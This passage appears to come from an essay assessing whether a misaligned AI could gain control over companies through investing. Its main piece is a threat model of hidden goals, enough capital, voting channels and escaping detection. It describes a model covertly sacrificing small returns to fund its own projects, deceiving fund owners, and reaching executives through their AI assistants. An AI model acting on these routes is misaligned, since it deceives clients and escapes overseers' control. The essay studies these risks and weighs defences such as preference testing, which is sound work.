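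A shared model could control companies even if each manager using it holds only a small stake. Suppose 40 managers each own 1% of every listed company and all let the same model decide how to vote. None of them reaches the 5% stake at which US law requires disclosure. If 72% of shares vote, as at Exxon, the 40 managers cast 56% of the votes and can elect the whole board. If they instead all refused to own the same group of companies, making up about a quarter of the market, those companies' cost of capital would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points, according to Berk and van Binsbergen's formula.

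Different voting policies would help prevent this, but the managers might not realise they needed them, because each would see only its own 1%. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) suggests that regulators, who already check models fund by fund, use those checks to measure how similar the funds are. It also warns against requiring every firm to use an approved standard model, which would make the firms more alike.

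### Losing control without a plot

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a misaligned model with a plan. As AI does more of the work, wages give people less influence over the economy, so their influence depends more on what they own. If owners then let models decide how to use their capital, they keep their wealth but no longer direct much of what it does. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss of influence to spread, since companies that depend less on people can lobby governments to depend less on people too.

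An owner could take back investment decisions at any time, but doing so might be expensive. If delegated portfolios earned one percentage point more a year, a saver who refused to delegate would have about a fifth less after 20 years. A pension fund's trustees would find that shortfall hard to justify to members.

This is the most plausible route to lasting influence, because it doesn't require deceiving anyone. But it depends heavily on the one-percentage-point advantage. The AI-run funds that savers can buy have shown no such advantage so far, and Bridgewater's human-led fund has earned more than its AI fund. Some companies are already adapting to software, such as start-ups that rewrite their websites for venture firms' screening tools, but changing keywords is a much smaller step than changing the business itself.

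### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The clearest case of algorithmic trading leading to influence over technology came from a fund manager financing a new company, not from influence in the boardroom of an existing one. High-Flyer, a Chinese quant fund manager, used machine learning to trade shares and built large computing clusters to do so. In 2023 its co-founder Liang Wenfeng started the AI company DeepSeek with High-Flyer's funding. When DeepSeek's cheap and capable reasoning model caught investors' attention in January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

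High-Flyer could never have moved Nvidia's share price that far by selling the company's shares. It had more effect by spending its trading profits on something new, much as the formula and the factory example would predict. Those profits didn't have to be enormous by the standards of the firms affected.

However, people made these decisions, and High-Flyer's trading models did not control what happened to the money. If a $4.5 billion fund gains 10% and the manager keeps a fifth of the gain, clients get $360 million and the firm gets $90 million. The model that made the trades gets nothing, and it would have to persuade or deceive the firm's owners to have any of the $90 million spent on its own goals. High-Flyer shows that trading profits can pay for powerful AI, but it would be a case of AI gaining power through capital only if the software also chose how to spend those profits.

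### The argument for danger

For a misaligned AI to gain power over companies by investing, four things would have to be true:

1. Hidden goals: the model pursues its own goal across many decisions and conceals it.
2. Enough capital: the model, or a set of copies with the same goal, directs a large amount of money.
3. A channel: that money comes with votes, board seats, vetoes or loan conditions that can change what companies do.
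4. No detection: nobody notices, or nobody who notices can stop it in time.

All four would hold one time in sixteen if each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, but they are not independent. A more capable model would probably attract more money and also be better at hiding what it did with that money, so the danger could grow quickly once it began to grow.

The evidence for hidden goals comes from experiments in which models deceive people or behave as if they were doing so. Nobody has shown a trading model pursuing a secret goal of its own for months. The Two Sigma case gives some reason to worry about detection, since the firm took 21 months to catch changes that it could have found by comparing its models' forecasts.

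### What stands in the way

Clients would probably leave a model that sacrificed a lot of their returns, but a small sacrifice is much harder to detect. Suppose a model runs $100 billion and gives up 0.1% a year. If the fund's returns differ from its benchmark's by about 3% in a typical year, a client looking only at returns would need around 3,600 years of data to be reasonably sure something was wrong. The model could lose $100 million a year this way, which would let it put $500 million a year into projects that, like the unprofitable factory, are worth 80 cents for every dollar they cost.

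Clients can test a model's preferences as well as look at its returns. A tester could show the model 1,000 pairs of companies that differ in only one respect, such as whether they buy services from the model's developer. A neutral model should pick each kind about half the time. If the model picked the developer's customers in 550 pairs, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500. The test costs little and can detect a small bias, but the tester has to guess which preference to look for.

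Client withdrawals are a good defence at a hedge fund but a weak one in venture capital and private equity, where the money is locked in and direct finance has the most influence. The 5% disclosure rule exposes a single fund that buys a large stake, but not 40 managers who own 1% each.

An outsider also can't gain power over some companies by buying shares. Broccardo and colleagues give the examples of Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, and Koch Industries, whose shares don't trade publicly. An AI that wanted influence over such a company would have to persuade the people in control or lend the company money when it was desperate. Most large listed companies have no controlling founder, so this objection applies to particular firms rather than to the economy as a whole.

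The best reason to doubt this is that an AI able to steer a company through its shares would have easier routes to power. It would have to win clients, earn good returns for years, build up votes in public and then persuade other shareholders. It could instead influence the company's executives through the AI assistant they already use, or gain access to the company's computers. A misaligned AI might still invest to raise money legally for those other routes. High-Flyer's owners used investing to fund other work, though unlike a misaligned AI, they didn't have to hide the spending.

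The weakest premise today is that an AI would control enough capital. The AI-run funds with published figures together hold a few billion dollars, most of it in a macro strategy that carries hardly any shareholder votes. Ordinary quant funds use learned models to invest larger sums, but those models mostly forecast prices and have no part in voting or negotiating with companies. In venture capital and buyouts, where investors gain real control over companies, people still make nearly all the final decisions.

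An AI model could gain influence over firms without any AI-run fund growing. If several of the largest asset managers relied on the same model for voting recommendations and rarely disagreed with it, the model would influence how trillions of dollars' worth of shares were voted, even if it managed no money.
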